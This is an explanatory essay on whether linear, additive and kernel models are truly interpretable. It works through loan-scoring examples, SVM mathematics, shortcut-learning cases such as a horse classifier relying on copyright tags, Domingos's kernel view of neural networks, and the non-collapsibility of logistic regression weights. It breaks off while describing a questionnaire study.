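# Were linear models, additive models and kernel methods ever interpretable?

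## The claim that simple models are transparent

A predictive model is a function that takes measurements of a case, called features, and returns a prediction. For example, it might take a loan applicant's income and debts and return the chance that the applicant will default. In the simplest models, the prediction is a weighted sum, which means that each feature is multiplied by a fixed number, called its weight or coefficient, and the results are added up. A neural network passes the features through layers of intermediate sums. It can have from a few dozen to trillions of weights, and most of them apply to quantities that have no name outside the network. This contrast is the basis for one of the most repeated claims in machine learning, that people can read regression-type models but not neural networks. Writers who accept the claim call the former transparent, or glass-box, and the latter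 black boxes. The term "black box" can also refer to a simple model whose owner keeps it secret.

The claim dates back at least to 2001, when the statistician Leo Breiman wrote that linear regression gives "a fairly interpretable picture" of how output depends on input but usually predicts less well than neural nets (quoted in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, 2025). *Intelligible Models for Classification and Regression* (Lou, Caruana and Gehrke, 2012) made the claim more definite. It defined interpretability to mean that "users can understand the contribution of individual features in the model", and graded families of models with plus signs. Linear models got three for intelligibility, additive models two, and models of unrestricted complexity one, while the grades for accuracy ran in the opposite order. Experiments support the accuracy grades, but they measured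 prediction error and did not involve readers, so the intelligibility grades are the researchers' judgement.

The wording has hardly changed since. Guidotti, Cinquini and colleagues (2025) write in *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* that a linear model "is directly interpretable through feature importance". Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), who compared sixteen methods on 216 datasets in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, credit linear models with "the highest degree of transparency". *IDEA* (2026), a framework for making the decisions of language models editable, uses logistic regression because its coefficients "directly quantify factor contributions", although a small neural network was 0.7 to 0.8 percentage points more accurate. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) recommends such models as the first choice wherever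 safety and regulation demand transparency.

A few papers qualify the claim that simple models are transparent. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) classifies linear models as inherently interpretable but acknowledges that correlated features and obscure inputs make them harder to interpret in most practical settings. *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* (2025) goes further and urges caution in calling additive models interpretable at all, or suitable for safety-critical use.

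### The models, with one loan applicant

Lenders have acted on this claim in credit scoring. The Fair Isaac Corporation, which produces the FICO score, trains credit models with logistic regression and gives interpretability as a reason, as Lipton notes in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016). Suppose a bank's credit model uses three features: income in thousands of dollars a year (x₁), the percentage of income that goes to debt payments (x₂), and the number of late payments in the past two years (x₃). The numbers below are invented.

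Linear regression predicts a quantity, here a credit score, as

ŷ = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + β₃x₃

Fitting the model means choosing the weights β that minimize the squared errors on past cases. Suppose the result is 50 + 0.5x₁ − 0.4x₂ − 6x₃. An applicant with an income of 60, a debt percentage of 25 and two late payments scores 50 + 30 − 10 − 12 = 58. One more late payment lowers any applicant's score by six points.

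Logistic regression puts the same kind of sum through an S-shaped function to get a probability, here of default:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + β₃x₃

The sum z is the log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), and the weights act on that scale, which makes them a little harder to read than they look. In the model z = −2 − 0.02x₁ + 0.04x₂ + 0.5x₃, each late payment adds 0.5 to z, but the resulting change in default risk depends on the applicant. A third late payment raises the risk from 23 to 33 percent for the applicant above. A first late payment raises it from 1.8 to 2.9 percent for an applicant with an income of 110 and a debt percentage of 5.

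The lasso is a way of fitting a linear model so that many weights come out at exactly zero. It minimises

Σ(y − ŷ)² + λ(|β₁| + |β₂| + |β₃|)

where the sum Σ runs over past cases and the analyst chooses the penalty λ. A larger λ leaves fewer features in the model. With three features there is little to gain, but a bank that starts from three hundred may end with ten, and the result is a sparse linear model. When two features carry much the same information, the lasso tends to keep one and drop the other, so a zero weight on income would show that the model ignores income. It would not show that income has nothing to do with repayment.

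A generalized additive model (GAM) replaces each weight with a curve:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + f₃(x₃)

E[y] is the expected outcome. The link function g leaves a score as it is, or turns a probability into log-odds. Each f is a shape function, which the analyst can plot and inspect separately. The curve for late payments might climb steeply from zero to one and barely move from four to five, a pattern no straight line can fit. Lou and colleagues give the real example of concrete, whose strength rises almost linearly with cement content but follows a curve with water content and age. They warn that the slopes of a plain linear model would mislead there. Linear models, which get the top grade for intelligibility, can therefore describe the data less accurately than additive models, which suggests that the grade measures only one kind of understanding.

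In their tests, linear and logistic models had on average 1.45 times the error of a standard GAM. Random forests, which average many decision trees and let features interact, had 0.84 times its error. To close part of that gap, *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions* (Lou, Caruana and colleagues, 2013) added a few terms for pairs of features, such as f₁₂(x₁, x₂), which a reader can view as a heat map. In the loan example, such a term could make debts count more against applicants with low incomes. An explainable boosting machine (EBM) is a GAM whose shape functions come from many small decision trees.

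Kernel methods predict by comparing a new case with stored training cases. Their place in this scheme is less settled. Lou and colleagues and Guidotti and colleagues both classify the best-known kernel method, the support vector machine, as opaque.

The alternative to a glass-box model is a post-hoc explanation, an account of what a black box did, produced by a separate method after training. The explanation may be a sentence, a list of similar past cases, or a map of the pixels that most affected the output. Billa and colleagues state the usual objection, that such accounts are approximations and may misdescribe the decision, whereas the weights of a linear model are the decision procedure itself. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued for interpretable models in high-stakes decisions because of this difference. But the two approaches overlap. One popular post-hoc method, LIME, explains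 a single decision by fitting a sparse linear model to the black box's behaviour on similar inputs, so it relies on linear models being readable.

### Three senses of transparency

Lipton, a computer scientist then at the University of California, San Diego, complained that papers called models interpretable without defining the word. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* divides transparency into three properties.

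Simulatability is a property of the whole model. A model is simulatable if a person can take its inputs and weights and work through every calculation behind a prediction in a reasonable time. The loan score easily qualifies because it takes only three multiplications and three additions. What counts as a reasonable time is subjective, but Lipton thinks the limits of human cognition keep the disagreement within several orders of magnitude. A linear model with enough features is therefore not simulatable, even though its form is simple.

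A model is decomposable if each of its parts (every input, weight and calculation) has an intuitive meaning of its own. This is close to what Lou and colleagues meant by intelligibility. Decomposability requires features that people understand, so the loan score would no longer be decomposable if x₃ were an anonymous code from a data broker. Guidotti and colleagues include the same requirement in their definition of an interpretable model. They then assume that analysts can always find or construct such features, for images and text as well as for tables, which leaves much of the difficulty unaddressed.

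Algorithmic transparency is a property of the training procedure. Linear regression provably has a single best set of weights, which fitting will find, provided no feature is an exact linear combination of the others. Deep networks have no comparable guarantee, and Lipton considers this advantage of linear models uncontroversial. But in an earlier KDnuggets essay, *The Myth of Model Interpretability*, he remarked that people who demand interpretability generally want to understand the model, and seldom the algorithm that produced it.

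Lipton disputes the claim that simple models are transparent by pointing to what a linear model must give up to predict well. In *Modeling Missing Data in Clinical Time Series with RNNs* (2016), Lipton, Kale and Wetzel predicted 128 diagnoses from 10,401 stays in a children's intensive care unit in Los Angeles, using hourly values of 13 measurements such as heart rate and blood glucose. A recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence one step at a time, received those values with a marker for each missing one. It scored 0.873 on a measure of how well a model ranks true diagnoses above false ones, where 1 is perfect and guessing from base rates gives 0.713. Logistic regression on the raw hourly values reached 0.824 at best.

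To raise logistic regression's score to 0.847, the researchers had to build 1,040 features by hand. Of these, 624 summarised the measurements, with slopes and percentiles over four stretches of time, and 416 summarised which measurements were missing. The second group has eight statistics for each of the 13 measurements in each stretch. One of these statistics is the standard deviation of the missing-value markers, which is largest when staff recorded a measurement in exactly half of the hours. Few doctors could say what the model's weight for this statistic means.

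With these features, the regression is no longer simulatable, because a single diagnosis takes 1,040 multiplications, and it is much less decomposable. Any nurse would recognise the network's inputs, but its two layers of 128 cells hold over 200,000 weights, which it applies again for every hour of the stay, and no single weight has an evident meaning. The network therefore does better than the regression only in the intelligibility of its inputs, which is a narrower result than Lipton's readers sometimes take from the example. A network would have to be much smaller to be simulatable. One with three inputs and four hidden units has 21 weights, counting constants, and a person could work out its output by hand much faster than that of the 1,040-feature regression. This supports Lipton's general conclusion if it is taken to mean that a model's size and choice of features matter at least as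 much as the family it belongs to.

### Reading the model and reading the world

Lipton's three properties all concern the model, but someone who studies a credit model often wants to learn about borrowers as well. A model's form can show what the model does without showing whether the relationships in it hold in the world. In *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!*, Lipton (2017) says that linear models are interpretable if the word means simple, but "decidedly not" if it means explaining which dynamics in the world the model depends on.

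In physics, Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026) make the same distinction in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*. They use "interpretability" for a model's structure and "explainability" for its scientific content. They point out that Newton's law of gravitation is equally interpretable whether the gravitational constant has its measured value or is set to 1. They allow that simple linear models may have both properties when the parameters have a real meaning.

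*Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, describes a 1990s project that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. The project's logistic regression gave asthma a negative weight, so a history of asthma lowered the predicted risk. The weight described the model correctly, but it was dangerous to believe that asthma itself made patients safer. Hospitals had been sending asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment brought their death rate below the average. Anyone who could read the weight could also set it to zero or reverse it. The project's neural networks were more accurate, but the team rejected them because nobody could tell what other patterns of this sort they contained. The case is good evidence that people can read a small linear model and benefit from it. But the doctors caught the error because they already knew that asthma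 is a danger, so the case is equally good evidence against taking a weight as a fact about the world.

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) showed that being true to the model and being true to the data can require different explanations, even of linear models. The researchers ranked features by Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a total among its contributors. A version that is true to the model credits each feature with β(x − μ), its weight times the difference between its value and the average. A version that is true to the data spreads credit over correlated features, and in one mortality model it gave credit to body mass index, which the model did not contain. For a logistic regression of loan defaults, moving applicants' features to the average in the order of the model-true ranking cut the predicted risk much faster than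 following the data-true ranking, so the model-true ranking would be more useful to a rejected borrower. The researchers then simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes and fitted a lasso. The data-true ranking recovered more of the 40, so it would be more useful to a biologist.

Different evidence could settle each question. Whether people can read a model is a fact about people, and the claim that they can is supported if those who receive the model can predict its output on new cases, or notice where it goes wrong, in the time they have. The claim is weakened if they do no better than people with a black box, or if the models that institutions use are too large for anyone to try to read.

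Whether a model's weights describe the world depends on how they behave when the data or the features change. Sharma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The limits of interpretability in multiple linear regression*, set two minimum conditions for physics. Weights should barely move when researchers refit the model on fresh data from the same source, and physically similar features should get weights of the same sign and comparable size. These conditions are necessary but far from sufficient, since the asthma weight could have been stable across samples from the same hospitals. Agreement with an experiment, or with a known truth as in the simulated gene data, would be stronger evidence that the weights describe the world. Conflicting weights in equally accurate models would be evidence against this, as would a weight that changes sign when another feature is added. In Lipton's example, the weight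 of flu vaccination in a model of flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the features also include old age, infancy or immune deficiency.

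## Support vector machines and other kernel methods

A linear credit model has one weight for each feature, whereas a kernel method has one for each past borrower that it stores. It scores a new applicant by using a function called the kernel to measure how similar the applicant is to those borrowers. Kernel methods were the leading approach to machine learning before deep networks overtook them, and the best known is the support vector machine (SVM). An SVM is much harder to read than a linear model, although its one-line formula can make the two look closely related.

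### The decision rule

An SVM computes a score

f(x) = Σ αᵢ k(xᵢ, x) + b

and puts a case in one class if the score is positive and in the other if it is negative. Here x is the new case, xᵢ is the i-th training case, and k(xᵢ, x) is the similarity between them. Training sets the number αᵢ, which is positive for stored cases of the positive class and negative for the others. Its size determines how much the stored case counts. The constant b shifts all scores equally.

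The rule comes from a linear model with a different set of features. Let Φ(x) be a list of new features computed from x, such as squares and products of the original ones. A linear classifier on that list has the form f(x) = ⟨w, Φ(x)⟩ + b, where w holds one weight per new feature and the angle brackets mean multiplying matching entries and adding up. The SVM chooses w and b to minimise

½‖w‖² + C Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢ f(xᵢ))

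where yᵢ is +1 or −1 according to the class of case i. The sum penalises the model for each training case that lies on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it, and the analyst chooses the size C of the penalty. The first term keeps w short, which keeps the gap between the classes wide.

Suppose that w had a part at right angles to the Φ(xᵢ) of every training case. That part would change no training score but would make w longer, so the best w has no such part. It must therefore be a weighted sum of training cases, w = Σ αᵢ Φ(xᵢ). *On the Equivalence between Neural Network and Support Vector Machine* (2021) gives this as the condition under which a model can use a kernel. Putting the sum in place of w gives f(x) = Σ αᵢ ⟨Φ(xᵢ), Φ(x)⟩ + b, and k(xᵢ, x) is shorthand for the term in angle brackets. A computer can often work out k directly, without ever computing Φ. The popular Gaussian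 kernel is

k(x, x′) = exp(−γ‖x − x′‖²)

The kernel equals 1 when two cases are identical and falls towards 0 as the distance between them grows, faster when γ is larger. Its feature vector Φ has infinitely many entries.

Training cases that lie well inside their own class get an α of zero, so they can be dropped from the model. The remaining cases are the support vectors.

Suppose a bank has records of only two borrowers and uses one feature, the percentage of income that goes to debt payments, measured in tens. The borrower at 2 (20 percent) repaid and counts as +1, and the borrower at 4 (40 percent) defaulted and counts as −1. With γ = 0.5, their similarity is exp(−0.5 × 2²) = 0.135. If C is large enough, the SVM gives the two borrowers scores of exactly +1 and −1. By symmetry b is zero and the weights are α and −α, so α(1 − 0.135) = 1 and α = 1.157. The score of a new applicant is 1.157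 times the difference between the two similarities:

| Debt payments (% of income) | Similarity to the borrower who repaid | Similarity to the borrower who defaulted | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.135 | 0.000 | 0.16 |
| 10 | 0.607 | 0.011 | 0.69 |
| 20 | 1.000 | 0.135 | 1.00 |
| 30 | 0.607 | 0.607 | 0.00 |
| 40 | 0.135 | 1.000 | −1.00 |

A person can check every step, and the signs are sensible. But the applicant with no debt payments scores only 0.16, far below the applicant who spends 20 percent of income on them, because the bank's records include no one with so little debt. Treating the score as a measure of creditworthiness would therefore lead a reader to wrongly advise this applicant to borrow more.

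### Weights in a space nobody can inspect

In the Gaussian SVM, w has infinitely many entries, and the computer never writes them out because it needs only the α's and the kernel. Anyone can inspect the α's, but they describe borrowers and don't directly describe features.

An analyst might look for an applicant z with Φ(z) = w, who would be the model's ideal borrower. This is the pre-image problem, and it usually has no exact solution. Under the Gaussian kernel, each Φ(x) corresponds to a bump-shaped curve centred on x, and w is a weighted sum of these bumps. In the example, w has a hill at 20 percent and a trough at 40 percent, and no single bump has that shape. The analyst can instead search for the z whose Φ(z) is closest to w, but the search may give different answers from different starting points.

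The number of support vectors also grows with the data. Every training case that the SVM gets wrong is a support vector, so if a tenth of borrowers behave in ways that the features cannot predict, a bank with 100,000 records will have at least about 10,000 support vectors. Ingo Steinwart proved in 2003 that, with a Gaussian kernel and suitable settings, the share of training cases that become support vectors tends to twice the lowest error rate any classifier could achieve as the data grows. By contrast, a linear model with three features has three weights and a constant, however many borrowers the bank adds.

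In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) used a Gaussian process classifier, a kernel method that keeps every training case, to predict whether chemical compounds cause mutations. Their model compared each new compound with 2,000 stored ones on 142 features, which takes 284,000 squared differences for one prediction. Lipton's hospital regression, which was already too large to simulate by hand, took only 1,040 multiplications. Algorithmic transparency is the only one of Lipton's three kinds that kernel SVMs clearly have, because the function that training minimises has no false minima where the search could get stuck.

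### Black boxes before deep learning

Specialists recognised the problem early and built separate tools to explain SVMs, including methods that extracted rules from them. In 2002 Haydemar Núñez and colleagues used support vectors and typical cases of each class to mark out regions of the input space, and turned each region into an if-then rule. In 2007 David Martens and colleagues used a simpler method for credit scoring, in which they replaced the true outcomes in the training data with the SVM's predictions and trained rule learners on the result. The rules were readable, but they were a post-hoc explanation, a second model that only approximated the SVM.

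Baehrens and colleagues observe that after using modern methods "we typically have a black box at hand". They wanted to explain individual predictions with the gradient, which lists how fast the output changes as each feature increases. They show that the gradient of f, the obvious choice for an SVM, can point the wrong way. In their illustration, a Gaussian SVM separates two clusters on a line. Beyond the outer edge of each cluster, the score drifts back towards zero, so its slope there points towards the wrong class. The same happens with the debt-free applicant, whose score rises from 0.16 to 0.69 with ten more points of debt. An analyst relying on this gradient would get the sign of debt's effect wrong for the safest applicants.

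To get around this, Baehrens and colleagues trained a second classifier to imitate the SVM's labels and took the gradient of its estimated class probabilities. They tried this on an SVM that told handwritten twos from eights in images of 256 pixels. The second classifier gave the same label as the SVM on 98 percent of test images. Here too the interpretable model was the second one, whose gradients often showed which strokes would turn a two into an eight.

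The chemical model outputs probabilities, so Baehrens and colleagues could use its gradients directly. Chemists already knew that ten of the groups of atoms in the data tend to cause mutations, and nine of these had mostly positive gradients. Epoxides, one of these groups, raised the predicted risk for most compounds but not for steroids, which matches a known exception. A linear model with one weight for epoxides could not have represented that exception. The kernel model had therefore captured real chemistry, but its users could see this only by running a separate analysis and checking it against prior knowledge.

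Some recent writers still count kernel machines as interpretable. Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022) write in *Can neural networks extrapolate?* that they allow "a direct interpretation of each prediction", because with a Gaussian kernel the closest training cases are responsible for the output. This is a fair description when a few recognisable cases dominate the sum. For example, a loan officer could learn something from the three past borrowers most like the current applicant. The description is much less helpful when thousands of moderately similar cases each contribute a little. Even a short list of similar borrowers does not show which features made them similar, or what the applicant would have to change to get a different decision.

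### Kernels that are easier to read

With a linear kernel, k(x, x′) = ⟨x, x′⟩, the support vectors combine into a single weight vector, w = Σ αᵢxᵢ, with one entry per original feature. The SVM then differs from other linear models only in how it is fitted, so it is as readable as any other linear model of its size. Neuroscientists, for instance, draw the weights of linear SVMs as maps of the brain.

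An additive kernel compares cases one feature at a time and sums the results, k(x, x′) = Σⱼ kⱼ(xⱼ, x′ⱼ). Changing the order of the sums in the decision rule gives

f(x) = b + Σⱼ fⱼ(xⱼ), where fⱼ(xⱼ) = Σᵢ αᵢ kⱼ(xᵢⱼ, xⱼ)

This is a generalized additive model, with the fⱼ as its shape functions. In 2005, Aleks Jakulin and colleagues used this property to draw SVMs as nomograms, charts on which a reader looks up points for each feature and adds them. They presented the charts as a way to understand a technique that people thought of as a black box. However, an additive kernel cannot represent interactions such as the steroid exception, and interactions are a common reason for choosing a kernel method.

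An SVM with very few support vectors is also easier to follow, as the two-borrower example shows, but noisy data rarely allow one.

### A linear classifier that recognised horses by a caption

A linear kernel does little to make an SVM interpretable if people can't interpret the features. *Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015) and *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) studied a set of linear SVMs that detected twenty kinds of object in photographs from PASCAL VOC 2007, a public benchmark of 9,963 images.

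The SVMs received a list of about 330,000 numbers computed from each photograph, called a Fisher vector, instead of its pixels. Software first shrank the photograph to at most 480 pixels a side, turned it grey, and described many small overlapping patches by 128 numbers each, which record the directions of edges. It then compressed the 128 numbers to 80. The researchers had sorted the patches of the training images into 256 overlapping clusters, each a typical visual pattern. For each cluster, the software recorded how strongly the new image's patches belonged to it and how their average and spread differed from the cluster's own. By the formula Bach and colleagues give, this makes 1 + 80 + 80 = 161 numbers per cluster, or 41,216 for all 256 clusters. The software did this for eight areas (the whole image, three strips and four quarters) and joined the results into the Fisher vector. After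 some rescaling, a linear SVM for each kind of object gave every number a weight.

The last step is linear, the form that people call transparent. Bach and colleagues show that the sum over support vectors collapses into one weight vector, so each entry of the Fisher vector contributes its weight times its value, plus an equal share of the constant. But a positive weight has no clear meaning when the entry is the spread of one compressed edge measurement in one cluster in one quarter of an image. Bach and colleagues therefore call linear SVMs on Fisher vectors a "non-linear black box" with respect to the pixels.

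The SVM scored 80.5 percent for average precision on horses, and a deep neural network scored 81.6 percent. Average precision measures how well a model ranks true horse images above the rest. To see what each model relied on, the researchers used layer-wise relevance propagation, a post-hoc method that divides the final score among the features and then traces each share back, step by step, to the pixels. Most of the network's score came from the horse and rider, while most of the SVM's came from the bottom left corner, where about a fifth of the horse images had a small copyright tag from the same online picture collection. Apparently nobody had noticed the tags, although the benchmark had been widely used for years.

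Lapuschkin and colleagues then edited images to test the finding. When they removed the tag from a horse photograph, the SVM no longer recognised the horse, while the network's output hardly changed. They also placed a sports car on a green meadow. The SVM correctly rejected this picture as a horse, but classified it as one after they added the tag. These are single images, but the pattern held more widely. The SVM recognised a considerably larger share of the horses in tagged images than in untagged ones, and the network did not.

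The tag cannot explain every correct answer, since four fifths of the horse images lack it. The researchers grouped the SVM's relevance maps automatically and found four patterns: a horse with its rider, the tag in upright pictures, the tag in wide pictures, and the hurdles of show-jumping courses. The SVM for boats relied mostly on water. The SVMs classified a shipwreck on land as an aeroplane.

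The comparison does not show that networks are sounder than SVMs in general. Lapuschkin and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the network's earlier training on ImageNet, a much larger and more varied collection than the PASCAL images to which they then adapted it. Another reason is that the images were divided into areas, which let the SVM weight patterns separately in each area.

The same study found that the network partly relied on plain strips at the top and bottom of an image to recognise aeroplanes. The network accepted only square images, so the researchers had padded oblong photographs with strips made by repeating the pixels at the edge. Aeroplane photographs often have plain sky at the edge, so their strips were often plain blue. Replacing the strips with random noise lowered the network's aeroplane score more than any other change, and filling them with sky blue lowered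 it least. In photographs without aeroplanes, adding plain strips of a suitable colour raised the score. This fault was milder than the SVM's because the network did not depend mainly on the strips, but it was harder to find. The researchers missed it when they looked through relevance maps by eye and found it only by grouping the maps automatically.

Text is usually easier to read than Fisher vectors because each feature is a word, but a kernel can hide the role of the words. The paper that introduced LIME, by Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin in 2016, describes an SVM with a Gaussian kernel that separated messages about atheism from messages about Christianity in old internet discussion groups, with 94 percent accuracy on test messages. LIME's explanation of one prediction gave high importance to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from email headers. "Posting" appeared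 in 22 percent of the training messages, and 99 percent of those were in the atheism group. On web pages about the same subjects, which lacked these headers, the SVM's accuracy fell to 57 percent. In a linear model of the same words, a large weight on "Posting" would have been visible. Linear models have this advantage over kernel methods only when the features have names, which the Fisher vector's did not.

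### Are neural networks kernel machines?

Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, argued in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine* (2020) that deep networks are roughly equivalent to a kernel method that memorises training data and compares new cases with it. He wrote that this "greatly enhances the interpretability of deep network weights". In an interview with the University of Washington's Allen School, *Uncovering secrets of the "black box"* (2020), he said that it would now be much easier to understand what a deep network is doing.

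The proof is short. Gradient descent trains a network by repeatedly moving its weights a small step in the direction that reduces the error on the training cases. Let ∇f(x) be the list of how much the output for x would change if each weight changed slightly. Each training case pushes the weights along its own ∇f(xᵢ), by an amount that depends on how wrong the network currently is about that case. The effect of the push on the output for a new case x is proportional to ⟨∇f(x), ∇f(xᵢ)⟩. This quantity is a kernel. It treats two cases as similar if the same changes to the weights would move both their outputs. Adding up all the pushes during training gives the final output as

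f(x) = b(x) + Σ aᵢ(x) K(x, xᵢ)

where K is the kernel summed over the whole of training, b(x) is the output before training began, and aᵢ(x) is an average of the errors on case i.

The formula resembles the SVM's, but aᵢ and b now depend on x. A stored borrower, who has one α for all applicants in an SVM, gets a different coefficient for each applicant, which Courtois and colleagues call difficult to interpret. Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2023), in *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models*, point out that a kernel machine's coefficients, by definition, do not depend on the new case. They describe Domingos's result as an ensemble of kernel machines rather than one machine with a single kernel to analyse. They also found that the formula, which assumes infinitely small training steps, has significant errors at the step sizes people use.

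Later work has repaired much of the mathematics behind Domingos's 2020 claim. Bell and colleagues derived an exact kernel form, with fixed coefficients, for classifiers that train with a standard loss and initially give the same output for every input. They computed it for small image networks. Guo, He and Morel (2026), in *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization*, extended Domingos's result to common randomised training methods such as Adam, although their version describes the average output over the randomness of training.

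The claim about interpretability is weaker because it assumes that kernel machines are easy to understand. The theorem also covers linear regression trained by gradient descent, and Courtois and colleagues show that in this case the formula is exact and K is the inner product ⟨x, x′⟩. Applying the formula to a loan model with three weights turns it into a sum over every past borrower, which is correct but much harder to use.

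For neural networks the expansion is worse. One network that Courtois and colleagues studied had 151 weights and was trained for 10,000 steps on 1,024 points. In kernel form, each of its predictions is a sum of about ten million terms, and each term compares two lists of 151 numbers. Frontier systems have far more weights and training data.

The kernel gave some insight in small experiments. When a network had to separate points on a ring from points in the disc inside it, points that were similar under the kernel were mostly close together, which fits common sense. In a more demanding experiment, the input was a row of 64 positions with two of them marked, and the network had to decide whether the middle of the row lay between the marks. After training on 1,024 examples, it answered correctly for all 2,016 possible inputs. The inputs most similar to a given one under the kernel were those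 that shared exactly one mark with it. Courtois and colleagues found it very hard to learn anything more about how the network separated the classes from these similarities. A plot of the underlying feature vectors was more helpful, since it showed separate groups for inputs with both marks on the left, both on the right, or one on each side of the middle. But a reader who did not already know the rule would have had to guess it from the plot.

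This experiment also counts against Domingos's description of networks as devices that memorise and compare. The network had found a rule that works on every possible input, and the theorem still applies to it. A model that can be written as a comparison with stored cases can therefore have learned something more general. Courtois and colleagues lean towards Domingos's view because a larger network, which filled in the outlines of shapes almost perfectly in tests, failed on outlines much more complicated than those it had trained on. That failure is evidence about how far the larger network generalised, but the kernel formula did not predict where it would fail. The researchers could not compute the kernel for that network because the calculation was too large.

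## Whether anyone can predict what a simple model will do

A logistic regression with two or three named features should pass Lipton's test of simulatability if any model does, because the arithmetic is short and every number is visible. But people who receive such a model usually get weights and want probabilities, and converting one to the other is harder than it looks.

### One weight, many effects

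Dervovic, Lécué and colleagues (2024), in *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?*, illustrate the difficulty with two people. A logistic regression puts Alice's risk of a bad outcome at 0.10 and Bob's at 0.25. Anyone at 0.5 or above counts as high-risk. Both want to know what would happen if one of their features rose by one unit, and both learn that the feature's weight is 1.61, the natural logarithm of 5.

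Because the weight acts on log-odds, Alice and Bob must start with their odds, the chance that the outcome happens divided by the chance that it does not. One more unit of the feature adds 1.61 to the logarithm of anyone's odds, which multiplies the odds themselves by 5. Odds of o correspond to a probability of o/(1 + o), which gives the last step:

- Alice's odds are 0.10/0.90 = 0.111. Multiplied by 5 they become 0.556, and her new risk is 0.556/1.556 = 0.357.
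- Bob's odds are 0.25/0.75 = 0.333. Multiplied by 5 they become 1.667, and his new risk is 1.667/2.667 = 0.625.

Alice's risk rises by 0.257 and she stays low-risk. Bob's rises by 0.375, which takes him over the threshold. Both had the same weight to predict from, and Bob could not have known from it that he would cross the threshold.

No other single number would have done better, because the effect depends on the starting risk, as it did for late payments in the loan model. With this weight, a risk of p becomes 5p/(1 + 4p):

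| Risk before | Risk after | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.048 | 0.038 |
| 0.10 | 0.357 | 0.257 |
| 0.25 | 0.625 | 0.375 |
| 0.50 | 0.833 | 0.333 |
| 0.90 | 0.978 | 0.078 |

The S-shaped curve is steep in the middle and flattens towards 0 and 1, since no probability can pass those limits. The effect of one feature on probability therefore depends on a person's starting risk, which depends on all the other features, even though the model contains no interaction terms. The usual defence of additive models, that a reader can take the features one at a time, holds for a logistic model only on the log-odds scale, which few people think in. On the probability scale, a reader can learn only the direction of a feature's effect from its weight alone.

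### Weights that depend on the other features

The weight itself can also change when the analyst adds a feature that has nothing to do with the first one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of a bank's applicants own their homes and half rent, and that missed payments are equally common in both groups. The default risks are:

| | No missed payment | Missed payment | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
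| Owners | 10% | 50% | 9 |
| Renters | 50% | 90% | 9 |
| All applicants | 30% | 70% | 5.4 |

A logistic regression that includes housing gives a missed payment a weight of ln 9 = 2.20. One that leaves housing out gives it ln 5.44 = 1.69. Both models describe the data correctly, and more data would not bring the weights together. Leaving housing out averages the probabilities for owners and renters, and because the S-curve bends, the odds calculated from that average differ from the average of the two groups' odds. Statisticians call this property non-collapsibility. An ordinary linear regression on the same data does not have it. A missed payment adds 0.40 to the risk for owners, for renters and for both groups combined.

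The shift can be large. In *Making apples from oranges*, Daniel, Zhang and Farewell (2020) construct a medical trial in which treatment multiplies every patient's odds by 10. When they leave out a strong predictor that is independent of treatment, the multiplier falls to about 1.6. Their predictor moves patients from near-certainty of one outcome to near-certainty of the other, which is rare in practice. Pearce (2026), in *Collapsibility in case-control studies*, considers the problem mostly trivial. In that paper's example, 22.5 percent of 40,000 people fall ill, and leaving out sex changes the odds ratio only from 2.50 to 2.43. The difference shrinks further when outcomes are rarer, so it would be small for a bank with few defaults in any group of borrowers.

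Non-collapsibility still misleads researchers. To check whether leaving out a feature distorted another feature's weight, many of them add the feature and see whether the weight changes by more than 10 percent. *Noncollapsibility and its role in quantifying confounding bias in logistic regression* (Schuster, Twisk and colleagues, 2021) shows that in logistic regression this check can indicate a distortion where none exists, and can overstate or understate a real one. Someone comparing the published weights of two banks' models could make a similar mistake. A person who has the full model can still work out its output, but non-collapsibility limits how far they can apply what they learned from one model to another.

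### A linear substitute, and a test of both

Dervovic and colleagues, who work at the bank JPMorgan, propose to remove the S-curve. Their linearised additive model takes a logistic model that someone has already trained and replaces the curve with three straight pieces. If z is the model's sum, the new output is

p = 1/2 + z/5.2

with anything below 0 set to 0 and anything above 1 set to 1. Of all functions made of three straight pieces, this one has the smallest squared error as an approximation to the S-curve. Each weight, divided by 5.2, is now a change in probability. The weight of 1.61 becomes 0.31, for Alice and Bob alike. Dervovic and colleagues add 0.31 to the original risks and get 0.41 and 0.56. Strictly, the new formula also moves the starting points, to 0.08 and 0.29, so its own predictions are 0.39 and 0.60. Either way Alice stays below the threshold and Bob crosses it, and both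 could have seen this with one addition.

To find out whether people predict the linearised version more accurately, the researchers sent a questionnaire to 101 AI researchers and practitioners at their own firm. Of the 46 who responded, 36 completed the training examples and answered enough questions to count. Each of six scenarios presented two models with two features each. Model B was a logistic regression and Model A was its linearised version, but participants did not know the model types or that the two were related. They saw the weights, a starting input, both outputs and a changed value for one feature. They then predicted whether each output would rise or fall and by roughly how much, choosing from 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 or "don't know". Before these six, three training scenarios showed how the outputs moved as a feature changed by increasing amounts.

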